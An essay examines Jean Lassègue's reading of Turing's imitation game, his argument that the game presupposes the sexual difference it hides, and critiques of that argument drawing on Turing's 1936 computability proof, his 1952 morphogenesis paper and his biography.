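# Jean Lassègue on Turing and the imitation game

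## Jean Lassègue, his writings on Turing, and the game Turing described

Jean Lassègue is a French philosopher and a director of research at the CNRS, France's national research organisation. Since the early 1990s he has written on the English mathematician Alan Turing (1912–1954), one of the founders of computer science. Most of what he says about Turing centres on *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950), which replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a question about the imitation game, a game of typed questions and answers. Many later readers have treated the paper as the founding document of artificial intelligence. Lassègue thinks that they have misread it and that the game cannot serve the purpose Turing gave it.

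Lassègue holds a doctorate and the agrégation in philosophy, the French competitive examination for teachers. In 2012, for the centenary of Turing's birth, the CNRS published a special issue of its magazine about him, *L'héritage d'Alan Turing*. The issue describes Lassègue as Turing's biographer and as a philosopher at the Centre de recherche en épistémologie appliquée in Paris. By 2020 Lassègue had moved to the Centre Georg Simmel, at the École des Hautes Études en Sciences Sociales.

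### The writings, 1993 to 2026

The earliest of these texts appeared in *Les contenants de pensée*, a 1993 collection in which Anzieu, Haag and other psychoanalysts wrote about how the mind contains and transforms its thoughts. Lassègue wrote the last chapter, about fifty pages on the Turing test and "the enigma of the difference of the sexes". He therefore started from the sex of the players, which is irrelevant to a contest between a machine and a human being.

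Two papers followed in 1996. *L'actualité de Turing* (Lassègue, 1996), written for a seminar on philosophy and mathematics at the École Normale Supérieure, widened the subject to inference in thought, calculation and biological forms. "What Kind of Turing Test did Turing Have in Mind?" came out in English in the journal *Tekhnema*. Longo and Lassègue (2020), in *Actualité de Turing*, still cite it first for their central argument about the game.

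Lassègue's book *Turing* followed two years later, in 1998, as a 210-page paperback from the Paris publisher Les Belles Lettres. In *Laplace, Turing et la géométrie impossible du "jeu de l'imitation"*, the mathematician Giuseppe Longo, later Lassègue's regular co-author, draws on the book for the idea that the 1950 paper divides Turing's intellectual path in two. In Longo's account, Turing was modelling a person who calculates in his work before that paper.

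Three of Lassègue's French articles discuss "the formal", meaning signs and rules, and "form", meaning shape. In 2002, he set the two side by side in the cognitive science journal *Intellectica*. In 2004, in the same journal, he described a development from the formal to form. In 2008, in *Matière première*, he associated the formal with the mathematician David Hilbert and form with Goethe.

Lassègue's fullest statement on the game in English is *Doing Justice to the Imitation Game: A Farewell to Formalism*, a chapter in *Parsing the Turing Test* (2008), a large anthology edited by Epstein, Roberts and Beber. Robert Epstein's introduction calls the chapter an "optimistic reinterpretation" of Turing's article, which seems at odds with its subtitle unless the optimism is about Turing. Longo also has a chapter in the book, on the difficulty of modelling continuous systems with machines that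 move in discrete steps.

From 2012, Lassègue and Longo wrote much of the work together. That June they spoke at the Turing centenary conference in Cambridge on Turing's comparison between mechanism and writing. Writing alone, Lassègue (2015) asked in *The Imitation Game*, a six-page piece with the same title as the then-recent film about Turing, whether readers might prefer the original. De Glas and Lassègue (2020) introduced a special issue of *Intellectica* on Turing's legacy with *Turing, from the Paradigm of Formal Writing to the Non-Written Emergence of Forms*, which argues that computation opens a new stage in the history of writing. In their own article in the issue, Longo and Lassègue accuse those who see computation everywhere in nature of wrongly claiming Turing's legacy.

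In March 2025, Hermann published *Les Machines intelligentes* (2025), a 222-page book by Turing, Lassègue and Longo built around texts by Turing that had mostly not been published in French. *L'empire numérique*, Lassègue and Longo's general study of the digital world, came out the same month. In *L'alphabet de l'esprit*, an earlier draft of its introduction, they proposed to explain the word "digital" through the concepts of writing, computation and the machine. Lassègue later contributed a chapter on delegation to machines and the loss of self to a volume on AI edited by Alombert, Leveau-Vallier and Loreaux (2026).

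### The game in Turing's paper

The game has three players, a man (A), a woman (B) and an interrogator (C), who can be a man or a woman. C sits in a separate room, knows the other two only as X and Y, and must say at the end which is the man and which is the woman. A tries to make C get it wrong, while B tries to help C. Turing thinks B's best strategy is probably to tell the truth. She can add that she is the woman and that C should not listen to the other player, but this doesn't help, because the man can say the same. Answers should be written or, better, typed, so that the players' voices don't give them away. Ideally, a teleprinter would connect the two rooms.

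Turing gives one exchange from this first version, in which the game's first question is about the body. C asks X how long X's hair is. X is the man in this example, and he might falsely reply that his hair is shingled (a short women's cut of the 1920s) and that the longest strands are about nine inches long.

Then a machine takes A's part. Turing asks whether C will now decide wrongly as often as when a man and a woman play, and he replaces the question whether machines can think with this one. The machine therefore has to fool the interrogator about as often as a man posing as a woman does. Turing gives no figure, but if men fooled their interrogators in four games out of ten, a machine would have to fool them in about four.

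He explains more clearly why he wants the screen. He thinks typed conversation draws a fairly sharp line between a man's physical and intellectual capacities. He sees little point in dressing a thinking machine in artificial flesh, and he does not want to penalise it for failing to shine in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. His next sample questions have nothing to do with men and women. The witness declines to write a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, takes half a minute to add 34,957 to 70,764 and gets it wrong by a hundred, then finds a checkmate in one move. Later in the paper, Turing explains that a machine playing the game would make such arithmetical mistakes on purpose, because its accuracy would otherwise expose it.

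Later in Turing's paper, the woman drops out of the game. Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, finds four pairings of A and B. A fifth arrangement, with no B, appears in Turing's reply to the objection that machines lack consciousness.

| Place in the 1950 paper | Player A | Player B | What C has to tell apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1, opening | a man | a woman | man and woman |
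| Section 1, end | a machine | a woman, by implication | machine and woman |
| Section 5 | a digital computer | another discrete-state machine | the copy and the original |
| Section 5, end | a digital computer | a man | machine and man |
| Section 6, on consciousness | a single witness | nobody | real understanding and parroting |

The third row relies on Turing's idea of a discrete-state machine, which jumps between a finite number of clearly distinct states. A table can list what the machine does in each state. A digital computer with enough storage and speed can mimic any such machine by working through its table, and Turing concludes that C could not tell the two apart.

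Turing's account of what the machine should imitate also changes, or at least becomes less clear. In section 2 he assumes that the machine's best strategy is to give the answers that would come naturally from "a man". He may mean a human being, as he often does. Taken literally, the phrase is hard to reconcile with section 1, where player A wants to sound like a woman. In the CNRS magazine's version, which follows the literal reading, the machine imitates a man who is imitating a woman.

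Gonçalves thinks Turing changed the game methodically, varying its conditions in the way the physicist Ernst Mach said thought experiments work. Two of the four pairings have known outcomes, since men can pass for women in parlour games and a computer can copy any discrete-state machine. The outcomes of the two that pit a machine against a human are open questions. The changes matter to Lassègue's argument because it needs the version with a man and a woman. When a man plays B against a machine, there is no difference of sex for C to detect, so anyone who reads the whole paper through that difference has to show why the first version governs the later ones.

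Turing also believed that in about fifty years' time it would be possible to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (the Manchester computer of 1950 had about 165,000) to play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. C would then be wrong at least three times in ten, whereas someone tossing a coin would be wrong five times in ten. Turing does not say who plays B in this forecast, and he does not connect the 70 per cent with the standard he set in section 1, the success rate of men. Almost immediately afterwards, he predicts that by the end of the century people will be able to speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to contradict them. Gonçalves takes this second forecast to restate the first in ordinary language.

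Promoters of practical contests took up the version with the five minutes and the percentage. That version led to the familiar Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a human being. The entry *The Turing Test* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still applies the phrase, in its proper use, to Turing's own proposal. Longo and Lassègue blame a "lazy tradition" for turning the game into a test, as if applying it mechanically were enough to vindicate a computational view of the mind. Their criticism of the simplified version is fair, but their objection to the word is weaker, because Gonçalves counts four places where Turing himself writes of his "test", and Lassègue used the phrase "Turing test" in two of his own titles.

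### The formalist interpretation

Lassègue opposes a reading of Turing's 1950 paper that he calls the formalist interpretation. In logic, a formal system consists of signs and rules for rewriting them, and a person can apply the rules without knowing what the signs mean. Formalist readers take thinking to be work of this kind and believe the game proves it. The players communicate by typing, which hides their bodies and lets a man pass for a woman. Formalists conclude that the difference between the two bodies doesn't show in the words. If a machine can do as well in the man's place, the difference between flesh and circuitry doesn't show either. They reason that the players have only the handling of symbols in common, so thought must consist in that, whatever body or machine carries it out.

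According to the article on artificial intelligence in CNRS's special issue, a few pages after Lassègue's remarks on Turing's life, one of Turing's presuppositions was that intelligence is independent of form. On this view, neither the physical difference between a man and a woman nor the difference in make-up between a man and a machine affects intelligence.

This claim is stronger than the one philosophers usually find in Turing's paper. *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* describes the orthodox interpretation as the view that a machine counts as thinking if and only if it plays the game as a human being would. Someone can accept that criterion without having an opinion about what thinking is made of, so an objection to the formalist interpretation may not count against the behavioural criterion.

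Turing's text gives the formalists some support. He dismisses computers' and nervous systems' shared use of electricity as a very superficial similarity and advises looking for "mathematical analogies of function" instead. But he also writes that the nervous system is "certainly not a discrete-state machine", a sentence Longo and Lassègue emphasize, and he allows that machines might do something that ought to be called thinking but is very different from what a man does. The last step of the formalist argument looks weak in any case, because something can be hidden and still be necessary, as a pianist's hands are in a gramophone recording.

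In the abstract of *Doing Justice to the Imitation Game*, Lassègue offers an alternative reading of Turing's paper as work in progress on the notion of form. He denies that it is a "Magna Charta of strong Artificial Intelligence". Strong AI is the thesis that a suitably programmed computer would literally have a mind.

### What "undecidable" means

Lassègue takes one more term from logic. Consider a yes-or-no question with endlessly many instances, such as whether a given whole number is even. A single mechanical procedure, looking at the last digit, gets every instance right, and this makes the question decidable. A question is undecidable when no mechanical procedure can answer it correctly in every case. Turing's example in the 1950 paper is about machines themselves: given a full description of some machine, will that machine ever answer "Yes" to any question? Suppose an engineer offers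 a device that settles all such cases. One can then describe another machine, built around a copy of the device, that does the opposite of whatever the device predicts about it. On that case the device either answers wrongly or never answers. Some other device may get the same case right, and will have its own point of failure. So "undecidable" does not mean difficult, or unsolved for the time being. (Logicians also use the word of a single statement that a given formal system can neither prove nor disprove.)

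Longo and Lassègue find "an undecidable" in the imitation game too, and locate it in the difference between the sexes, which the reader of the paper must be both able and unable to see. This extends the term by analogy. The game has no infinite family of cases and no procedure that a proof could show to fail, so their use of the term depends on their argument about the reader and is not supported by Turing's theorem.

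## The argument that the imitation game cannot do what it sets out to do

Lassègue's argument about the reader of Turing's paper exists in two versions. In the version he published with Longo in 2020, the reader has to tell a man from a woman. In his own earlier chapter, *Doing Justice to the Imitation Game*, the reader has to tell a human being from a computer. The 2020 version is easier to follow. Longo and Lassègue argue as follows:

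1. The game's declared goal is that the interrogator should no longer be able to tell the players apart, whether they are man, woman or machine.
2. To judge whether the game has reached this goal, the reader has to identify with the interrogator, who fails.
3. To imagine a round of the game at all, the reader has to picture players of different sexes, and so has to go on telling them apart.
4. The reader therefore has to occupy two incompatible positions, able to see the physical difference between the players and unable to see it.
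5. The game presupposes the difference that it should make disappear, so the conditions for setting it up keep it from reaching its goal.

The chapter repeats the argument with different players. Lassègue calls the round between a man and a woman game #1 and the round between a machine and a woman game #2. In game #2, the reader has to stand both outside the game, knowing that one player is human and the other is a machine, and inside it with the fooled interrogator, treating that difference as gone. Lassègue calls this double position "imaginary" and thinks it can never become formal.

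He adds a point that the 2020 version mostly leaves out. One can describe a computer as plastic, wiring and silicon, or as a discrete-state machine, without begging the question, but nobody has shown that a person divides into hardware and software. Readers who agree that the body is irrelevant when a person plays have already accepted this division, which the game had to establish by experiment.

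### A blind wine tasting

Suppose a magazine reports on a blind tasting. In each trial, the taster gets two glasses, a burgundy and a pinot noir from Oregon, and has to say which is the burgundy. After a hundred trials he has been right 52 times. A table beside the article lists which glass held which wine, so the reader knows the answer to every trial. She can understand why the taster couldn't tell the wines apart, and even sympathize with him, while still knowing which was which. There is no contradiction in this, because she has seen the labels and he hasn't.

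Turing's reader is in the same situation. He can imagine being unable to tell X from Y by their typed answers while knowing, because Turing has told him, that X is the man. These two positions would conflict only if he had to both succeed and fail at telling the players apart using the same evidence, and Turing never asks for that. In any case, someone has to know who is who, or nobody could count the interrogator's mistakes.

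Lassègue's chapter allows a reply to the comparison with a wine tasting. A tasting ends in a verdict about taste, and it would be odd to conclude from it that soil and grape have nothing to do with what a wine is. Formalist readers draw a similarly broad conclusion when they infer from the game that the body has nothing to do with intelligence. The interrogator's wrong guesses support that conclusion only if whatever matters to intelligence shows in the words. Lassègue's charge is that assuming this begs the question, and the comparison with a wine tasting doesn't answer it. Turing's paper gives the charge some support, because he counts the fairly sharp line between physical and intellectual capacities among the advantages of his question but doesn't argue that there is such a line.

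Lassègue draws support from Andrew Hodges, Turing's biographer, who saw a flaw in the comparison with the man and the woman. A man who passes for a woman is still a man, yet Turing wants a successful imitation of intelligence to count as intelligence. Lassègue's explanation is that game #2 works only for a reader who already takes intelligence to be something formal. Another possible explanation is that some abilities are very hard to imitate without having them. For example, anyone who convincingly imitates a person good at mental arithmetic, by consistently giving correct answers to sums nobody has prepared, can do arithmetic. Turing needs intelligence to resemble arithmetic in this respect. That assumption is also controversial, but it does not require holding that thought is the handling of symbols.

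So the weaker claim survives. The game depends on a difference between the players that it can hide but cannot produce or abolish. This is worth saying to a formalist, but it is equally true of a drug trial in which a sealed list records who received the placebo, and nobody thinks the list ruins the trial. The stronger claim, that the game fails, holds only if Lassègue is right about what the game is for.

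### What counts as success

Lassègue's argument seems weaker here. Turing's machine only has to fool the interrogator as often as a man does, so interrogators could still be right in most games and the players need not be indistinguishable. Lassègue describes a more demanding test, meant to show that telling a human being's words from a computer's "lies beyond human decision". Turing forecast only that interrogators would be right 70 per cent of the time in 2000, but Lassègue reads this as part of a trend in which they are right every time in 1950 and eventually only half the time, like people guessing.

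The same assumption lies behind Lassègue's objection to the step from game #1 to game #2. He imagines an onlooker who watches the man and the woman play, concludes that the interrogator will never tell them apart, and replaces the man with a computer. No finite number of questions could show the onlooker that the difference will stay hidden for ever, so Lassègue concludes that the onlooker must have believed from the start in a clean break between the physical and the intellectual.

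Turing's paper has no such onlooker and doesn't need one. In a passage that Gonçalves reprints, an imagined questioner suggests using a number of interrogators and compiling statistics. Turing doesn't object to the method and says only that he isn't asking how the computers of 1950 would do. An experimenter using statistics would play both versions many times and compare the error rates. In a footnote, Lassègue mentions a suitable tool, sequential analysis, which Turing had come to know during the war. He calls the length of a game a typical problem for it. Sequential analysis lets an experimenter decide, as each result comes in, whether there is enough evidence to stop, given an acceptable risk of error, and it requires no opinion about mind and body.

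Turing's standard has its own problem, however. If men never fooled the interrogator, a machine could equal them by never fooling anyone either. Adam (2004), in *Testing the Turing Test*, asked whether a man really can fool the interrogator, and remarked that nobody had questioned this in the 53 years since Turing's article. There is some evidence that typed conversation hides a person's sex fairly well. Shah and Warwick, in *Imitating Gender as a Measure for Artificial Intelligence*, describe an experiment with five-minute conversations in which an interrogator took a woman studying cybernetics for a man. In the same experiment an interrogator took a man for a woman, and apparently neither the woman nor the man was trying to mislead anyone. But Turing's standard depends on how often the interrogator is fooled, and two mistakes are too few to estimate that.

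### Why the machine takes the man's place

The last argument in Lassègue's chapter concerns who replaces whom. Turing thinks the woman does best to tell the truth, but Lassègue sees no reason why truthfulness should be her part. The man has a real strategy, because he imitates her. The machine imitates human beings of either sex, making deliberate mistakes in arithmetic. Lassègue sees a ranking in this, with the woman, who "can imitate nobody but herself", at the bottom, the man above her, and the machine at the top. Since the machine replaces the man and never the woman, the game suggests that only a man could play as a computer does. He concludes that the difference of the sexes is "only denied" and continues to operate in secret. He had said much the same in *Tekhnema*, where, as Shah and Warwick quote him, he found a "secret connection between gender and intelligence".

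Part of this has an innocent explanation. If the machine took the woman's place while the man stayed, both players would be pretending to be a woman, and the interrogator's question would have no right answer. So the machine has to replace the player who is pretending. Still, Turing could have had the woman pass for a man and the machine replace her, and Lassègue is entitled to ask why he didn't. The ladder doesn't last, because by the end of section 5 of Turing's paper a man is playing B. If B is still the truthful player, as in the opening game, this puts a man on the rung that Lassègue thinks Turing kept for women.

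### The comparison with undecidability

In 1936 Turing proved that no machine can decide, for every formula, whether it follows from the axioms of a system that includes arithmetic. Lassègue compares the interrogator to the machine in that proof that can supposedly decide every case. The interrogator asks questions, receives answers and has to give a verdict, but the reader sees from outside that the interrogator cannot reach one. The chapter first presents this comparison as part of the formalist interpretation, and Lassègue then turns it against the formalists. On his account, nobody can settle whether the physical difference between the players matters, since the reader has to treat it as both relevant and irrelevant.

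Longo and Lassègue extend the comparison to the reader of the 1950 paper. In 1936 Turing kept strictly to calculation and found that some things cannot be calculated. They think a reader who keeps strictly to the 1950 paper's computational model of the mind similarly comes up against a dimension that the model can't reach. This undecidable dimension is inaccessible within the game, they write, but one can think about it by reflecting on the game.

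The parallel with Turing's proof is attractive but inexact. The proof needs a case built around the machine that will fail on it, and nobody builds a player around the interrogator. The machine is also certain to fail, whereas interrogators make mistakes only some of the time. Besides, people who follow the proof are like the reader with the table of wines. They know something about the machine that it cannot compute, and nobody accuses them of holding a contradictory position.

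### Why the difference has to be one of bodies

Lassègue's argument doesn't depend on the players' sexes. Kind, in *Computing Machinery and Sexual Difference*, discusses a version of the game in which the interrogator has to find the American. Its reader would have to know which player was the American while identifying with an interrogator who didn't, so Lassègue's five steps would apply unchanged, and anything they prove about sex they would also prove about nationality. Kind does point out a difference between the two games. In 1950, people took sex to have only two values, so an interrogator who has found the woman knows that the other player is a man, but one who has found the American still doesn't know the other player's nationality.

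The body matters to Lassègue because he and the formalists disagree about whether thought needs one. A difference of nationality would not affect that disagreement. For Longo and Lassègue, human beings work out what the organic matter of their own bodies means to them through sexual difference, so a game that seems to eliminate this difference would also seem to eliminate the body.

Lassègue's chapter goes further and calls sexual difference an initial condition, the starting point from which two human beings diverge. He contrasts this with the computer, whose designers made it insensitive to small initial differences. This looks like a play on words, because when physicists call a system sensitive to its initial conditions, they mean that differences too small to measure can grow until they change the outcome. The chromosomes that usually determine an embryo's sex are easy to tell apart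 under a microscope, and their effects are fairly predictable. *Prince et princesse 0 et 1* (2016), a French reading close to Lassègue's, relies on a similar analogy. It argues that the man uses language to subvert the duality of the sexes, while the machine can compete only by making another duality absolute, the zeros and ones of binary code.

### Other explanations of the man and the woman

Most philosophers think the man and the woman are incidental to the game. Kind calls this the standard interpretation, on which the test pits a human against a machine. She quotes the cognitive scientist Robert French, who found almost universal agreement that the original version adds nothing of substance, and Hodges, who called it a "red herring". Shah and Warwick also regard the first game as preparation for the real one.

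They have good evidence in the paper itself. The specimen questions are about sonnets, sums and chess, and Turing assumes that the machine should give the answers a man would give. He gave clearer evidence in January 1952, when the BBC broadcast *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said to Think?*, a discussion between Turing, the mathematician Max Newman, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. Turing described a jury, whose members should not be experts on machines, putting questions to a hidden witness. The machine has to pretend to be a man and must fool a considerable proportion of the jury. This version has no woman and no man pretending to be one. They are also absent from Turing's 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, which describes a chess experiment with three men. One of them has to guess whether his opponent is another player or a set of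 written rules that the third man works through by hand.

A minority of readers think that the machine has to pass for a woman. According to Kind, Saul Traiger argues that replacing one player presupposes that the game stays the same, so the machine takes over the man's task. The interrogator would then have no idea that a machine was playing. Gualtiero Piccinini, whom Shah and Warwick cite, answers that Turing would have said so if he had wanted to keep this from interrogators. Most of this minority don't think the players' sex itself matters and would accept a game about nationality. Judith Genova, the exception, thinks that Turing chose the sexes deliberately, to show that people can cross any boundary. Lassègue agrees with her that the choice matters but thinks that the boundary holds.

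The chess game of 1948 and the broadcast of 1952 are strong evidence of what Turing wanted to test, but they don't explain why he opened his 1950 paper with a man and a woman. Gonçalves looks for the reason in 1949, when, by his account, Turing met the strongest opposition. The philosophy department at Manchester held two discussions on mind and machine that year, in October and December. Gonçalves quotes a Christmas postcard from a participant, Jules Bogue, which places Turing and Jefferson together at the second. Jefferson had already attacked the idea of thinking machines in his Lister Oration, *The Mind of Mechanical Man*. He argued there that nervous mechanisms alone could not explain men or animals, partly because sex hormones affect behaviour.

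Against this background, the first game looks like an answer to an opponent. Gonçalves reduces Turing's various questions to one, whether A can imitate the intellectual stereotypes of B's type well enough to deceive C despite their physical differences. A man passing for a woman is the everyday case in which this is possible. Turing's paper fits this account quite well. It quotes a passage of the oration in which Jefferson denies that a machine could be "charmed by sex", and the request for a sonnet takes up Jefferson's demand for one. If Gonçalves is right, Lassègue is also right that the difference between the sexes matters to the game. But Turing would then have had a plain reason for using it, and we would have less need of Lassègue's own explanation, which appeals to a fantasy of abolishing that difference.

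The postcard shows who was in the room but doesn't mention sex. Minutes or a letter in which somebody at Manchester brought up hormones, or the minds of women, would considerably strengthen Gonçalves's case. A draft in which Turing called the first game a warm-up would favour the standard interpretation, and instructions to keep the interrogator ignorant of the machine would favour Traiger's. Lassègue needs Turing's reasoning to depend on the difference between the sexes somewhere after the opening, and it hardly does. The closest passage is in section 3, where Turing wants to avoid counting people born in the usual way as machines. He considers requiring the engineers to be all of one sex, then drops the idea because he thinks it is probably possible to grow a complete person from a single skin cell.

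## Mechanism in Turing's life and work

Lassègue also finds support for his reading in Turing's other papers and in his life. Lassègue and Longo argue that Turing thought by putting himself in the place of whatever he was studying. In 1936 he imagined himself as a machine, in 1950 he explored from the inside what it is to be a man, a woman or a machine, and in 1952 he imagined himself as a living form. They compare him to Archimedes, who is supposed to have discovered the law of buoyancy by imagining himself as a body in water. They also notice that Turing talks to his readers, which is unusual in mathematics. In the 1952 paper, for example, he tells people who can't follow the equations which sections to try.

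Earlier versions of this account divide Turing's work into two periods. Longo's *Laplace, Turing et la géométrie impossible du "jeu de l'imitation"* follows Lassègue's 1998 book in placing the division at the 1950 paper, and describes the later work as the study of the shapes that diffusing chemicals can produce. Lassègue's *The Evolution of Turing's constructivism* (2004) distinguishes the periods by what Turing meant by a form. In the first, a form is an arrangement of signs, and rules for rewriting signs can model a mental act. In the second, a form is a stage at which a developing process settles down, and a mental act produces forms. In all these accounts, Turing starts from mechanism and moves away from it.

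### 1936: a person who calculates by rule

In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936), Turing addressed the decision problem (*Entscheidungsproblem*), in which David Hilbert asked for a mechanical method of telling whether any given formula is provable. Turing began with a human "computer", a person working out the digits of a number on paper ruled into squares, like a child's arithmetic book. The person's next step depends only on the symbols in front of him and on his state of mind, and he has a finite number of possible states. He can change a symbol, move along the paper and pass into another state without understanding what the symbols mean. A device with the same table of rules could do his work. Longo and Lassègue describe this as a man making himself a machine, rather than a machine becoming human.

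The text partly supports them. In a passage reprinted in *Turing on Computability*, Turing admits that his arguments are fundamentally appeals to intuition, so readers have to consult their own experience of doing sums. But he also imagines a human computer who does one step at a sitting and leaves himself a note about how to continue. The note replaces his state of mind, so the argument no longer depends on anyone's inner life.

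Turing then looked for something that no such machine can do. His machines print sequences of 0s and 1s. In a slightly simplified form, the diagonal argument goes like this:

1. Each machine has a finite table of rules. One can code the table as a whole number and so put all the machines in a numbered list.
2. Some machines get stuck and stop producing digits. Suppose that a mechanical method could identify them. Cross them off, and every remaining machine prints an endless sequence.
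3. Write these sequences under one another. Take the first digit of the first, the second digit of the second and so on down the diagonal, and swap every 0 and 1. If the sequences began 010, 111 and 001, the diagonal would be 011 and the new sequence would begin 100.
4. The new sequence differs from every sequence on the list in at least one place, so no machine on the list prints it.
5. Yet a machine could print it. It would use the supposed method to find each good machine, imitate that machine as far as the digit it needs, and print the opposite digit. (Turing had already described a universal machine, which can imitate any other from its coded table.) This machine never gets stuck, so it belongs on the list.
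6. That is a contradiction, so the supposed method doesn't exist.

Turing worried that readers would suspect a trick in this version. In the proof he preferred, the machine copies the diagonal digits unchanged and gets stuck when it reaches its own place in the list and has to imitate itself. Since a formula can describe what a machine will do, a method for deciding every formula would also settle questions of this kind about machines, so the method Hilbert wanted doesn't exist either.

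Longo and Lassègue stress that Turing's 1936 result is negative. Hilbert had hoped for certainty from deductions that a machine could carry out, and Turing put himself in the machine's place and found a question it could not answer. They group him with Poincaré, who showed that equations can determine a motion and still leave it unpredictable, and with Gödel, who constructed an undecidable statement in arithmetic. They doubt that anyone today could get a grant for a project that aimed to say "no, it's impossible". Readers who remember the 1936 paper as a proof about limits will be less inclined to read the 1950 paper as a promise that machines can do everything.

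Longo and Lassègue are right about the theorem, but the paper also has a positive result, the universal machine, which step 5 needs. They credit this machine with inspiring the later separation of software from hardware. In his 2002 article, Longo wrote that the extraordinary result of those years was that this abstract machine can calculate everything, meaning everything calculable.

### 1952: how diffusion can make a pattern

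In *The Chemical Basis of Morphogenesis*, Turing (1952) asked how an embryo that starts as a nearly uniform ball of cells acquires parts. He supposed that certain chemicals, which he called morphogens, react with one another and diffuse through the tissue. Diffusion normally evens out concentrations, as when a drop of ink spreads through a glass of water, but Turing found that it can also make them uneven.

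His simplest example has two cells and two morphogens, with concentrations X and Y. In each cell, reactions change the concentrations at these rates:

dX/dt = 5X − 6Y + 1

dY/dt = 6X − 7Y + 1

X speeds up the production of both substances, and Y slows it. When X and Y are both 1, neither changes, and in an isolated cell this balance is stable. If x and y are small departures of X and Y from 1, then x changes at the rate 5x − 6y and y at the rate 6x − 7y. Subtracting the second rate from the first shows that the gap between x and y shrinks at a rate equal to its own size. Once the gap has closed, x and y each shrink at a rate equal to their own size. A surplus of X leads to more X for a while, but it also leads to more Y, which then reduces both.

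Now let the chemicals leak between the cells. For each unit of difference in concentration, X crosses at the rate 0.5 and Y at the rate 4.5, nine times as fast. Suppose that chance has left 1.06 of X and 1.02 of Y in the first cell, and 0.94 and 0.98 in the second. This is what happens in the first cell:

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration | 1.06 | 1.02 |
| Rate of production by the reactions | +0.18 | +0.22 |
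| Rate of loss to the second cell | −0.06 | −0.18 |
| Net rate of change | +0.12 | +0.04 |

The second cell changes by the same amounts in the opposite direction. Each surplus grows at a rate of twice its size per unit of time, so the difference between the cells doubles about every 0.35 units. Y would restrain X in the first cell, but most of the new Y diffuses into the second, where it lowers X further. In an isolated cell, the surplus of 0.06 would have risen to about 0.11 and then died away.

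Turing chose these numbers to keep the arithmetic easy and warned that such reactions were not the most likely ones in nature. He also pointed out that exponential growth cannot continue indefinitely, so the example explains how a pattern begins but reveals little about its final form. A real system would also rarely start in an unstable balance. He compared the way it might reach one to a mouse climbing a hanging rod. The rod stays steady until the mouse gets high enough, then starts to swing.

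The same mechanism can produce evenly spaced peaks of concentration in a ring of cells. Turing suggested that it might explain the tentacles of *Hydra*, a small freshwater polyp. Franceschelli (2020), in *And the rod starts to swing*, notes that chemists first observed such patterns in an experiment in the 1990s. She also mentions signs of a similar mechanism in the mouse's toes and ridged palate, though the model's relevance to biology is still controversial.

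### Form without a program

For Longo and Lassègue, the 1952 paper is important because the two cells contain no plan of the pattern they produce. Turing, who had separated a machine's instructions from its physical structure, now described matter taking shape without any instructions. He presumes that genes act only as catalysts, setting the speed of reactions. Franceschelli contrasts this with *What Is Life?* (1944), in which the physicist Erwin Schrödinger described the chromosomes as both the architect's plan and the builder's craft.

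This is a fair description of the model, but Longo and Lassègue also say that Turing opposed the use of programs in biology, and there is little evidence for that. Turing opens his paper by promising a possible mechanism by which genes "may determine the anatomical structure" of an organism. In a later manuscript, which Franceschelli quotes, he suggests that this mechanism might be the main way the chemical information in the genes becomes geometrical form. He seems to have been filling a gap in the genetic account, and Franceschelli thinks he meant neither to oppose genetics nor to ignore it.

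Longo and Lassègue also misread the word "falsification". Turing calls his model a simplification and an idealization, "and consequently a falsification", meaning that it distorts the real embryo. They take him to mean refutation, and conclude that he wanted to refute the need for a genetic code. As *Do Turing Patterns Provide a Chemical Basis of Morphogenesis?* points out, Turing's paper came before Watson and Crick's work on DNA, so he could only have had in mind an early version of the idea of a genetic code, such as Schrödinger's.

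They also emphasize chance, because fluctuations too small to measure start the process. In the two-cell example, though, chance mainly determines which cell ends up with more X, while the chemistry makes the cells differ. Turing's main case is also less continuous than their account suggests. Concentrations vary smoothly, but the ring consists of separate cells, and he computed one example on the Manchester computer. This doesn't undermine their reading, because the program was in the computer rather than in the cells.

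### The game as a way of hiding

Longo and Lassègue connect the game with the danger Turing lived in. Sex between men was a crime in England, and during the Cold War the authorities saw homosexuals as potential traitors. Longo and Lassègue see the man's part in the game as a kind of camouflage, in which he hides a fact about his body from the interrogator. In their view, becoming a machine had been a way of doing logic in 1936 but was a way of keeping one's sexuality private by 1950. They add that it is as if Turing had already imagined his 1952 police questioning and built its conditions into the game.

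Turing certainly had something to hide. The CNRS issue quotes Shaun Wylie, who worked with him on German codes during the war. Wylie thought it just as well that the security services didn't know Turing was homosexual, because they would have dismissed him and "we would have lost the war". But in the imitation game the interrogator has to find out something different, which player is the woman. Nobody doubted Turing's sex, and none of the specimen questions comes near the subject of whom a player sleeps with.

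The dates matter here, and also for the three phases:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 1950 | *Mind* publishes the paper on the imitation game |
| 8 February 1951 | Turing writes that he is working on embryology |
| 9 November 1951 | The Royal Society receives the morphogenesis paper |
| January 1952 | The BBC broadcasts the discussion of thinking machines |
| 7 February 1952 | Detectives question Turing, and his arrest follows |
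| 15 March 1952 | Turing finishes revising the morphogenesis paper |
| 31 March 1952 | He pleads guilty to gross indecency |
| 14 August 1952 | The morphogenesis paper appears in print |
| 7 June 1954 | Turing dies |

Turing had gone to the police himself, about a burglary. According to Hodges's biography, when they questioned him he soon admitted the affair and wrote a long statement for the detectives, which a player trying to fool the interrogator in the imitation game wouldn't do. The court put him on probation on condition that he accepted hormone treatment.

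Turing's trial came between the revision and the printing of the 1952 paper, and he continued the work afterwards. Longo and Lassègue wrongly place the trial after the paper and write that it tore him away from the subject. Dawes (2016), in *After 1952*, describes Turing's later drafts on the arrangement of leaves and the development of the daisy, which use much harder equations than the published paper. One of them anticipates a model that Swift and Hohenberg published 23 years after his death. Franceschelli dates one of the manuscripts on leaves to 1954.

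The two authors also write that English law finally protected Turing, along with 49,000 other men, on 31 January 2017. The Queen had already pardoned him individually in December 2013. The 2017 law posthumously pardoned men convicted of acts that are no longer crimes, and let living men apply.

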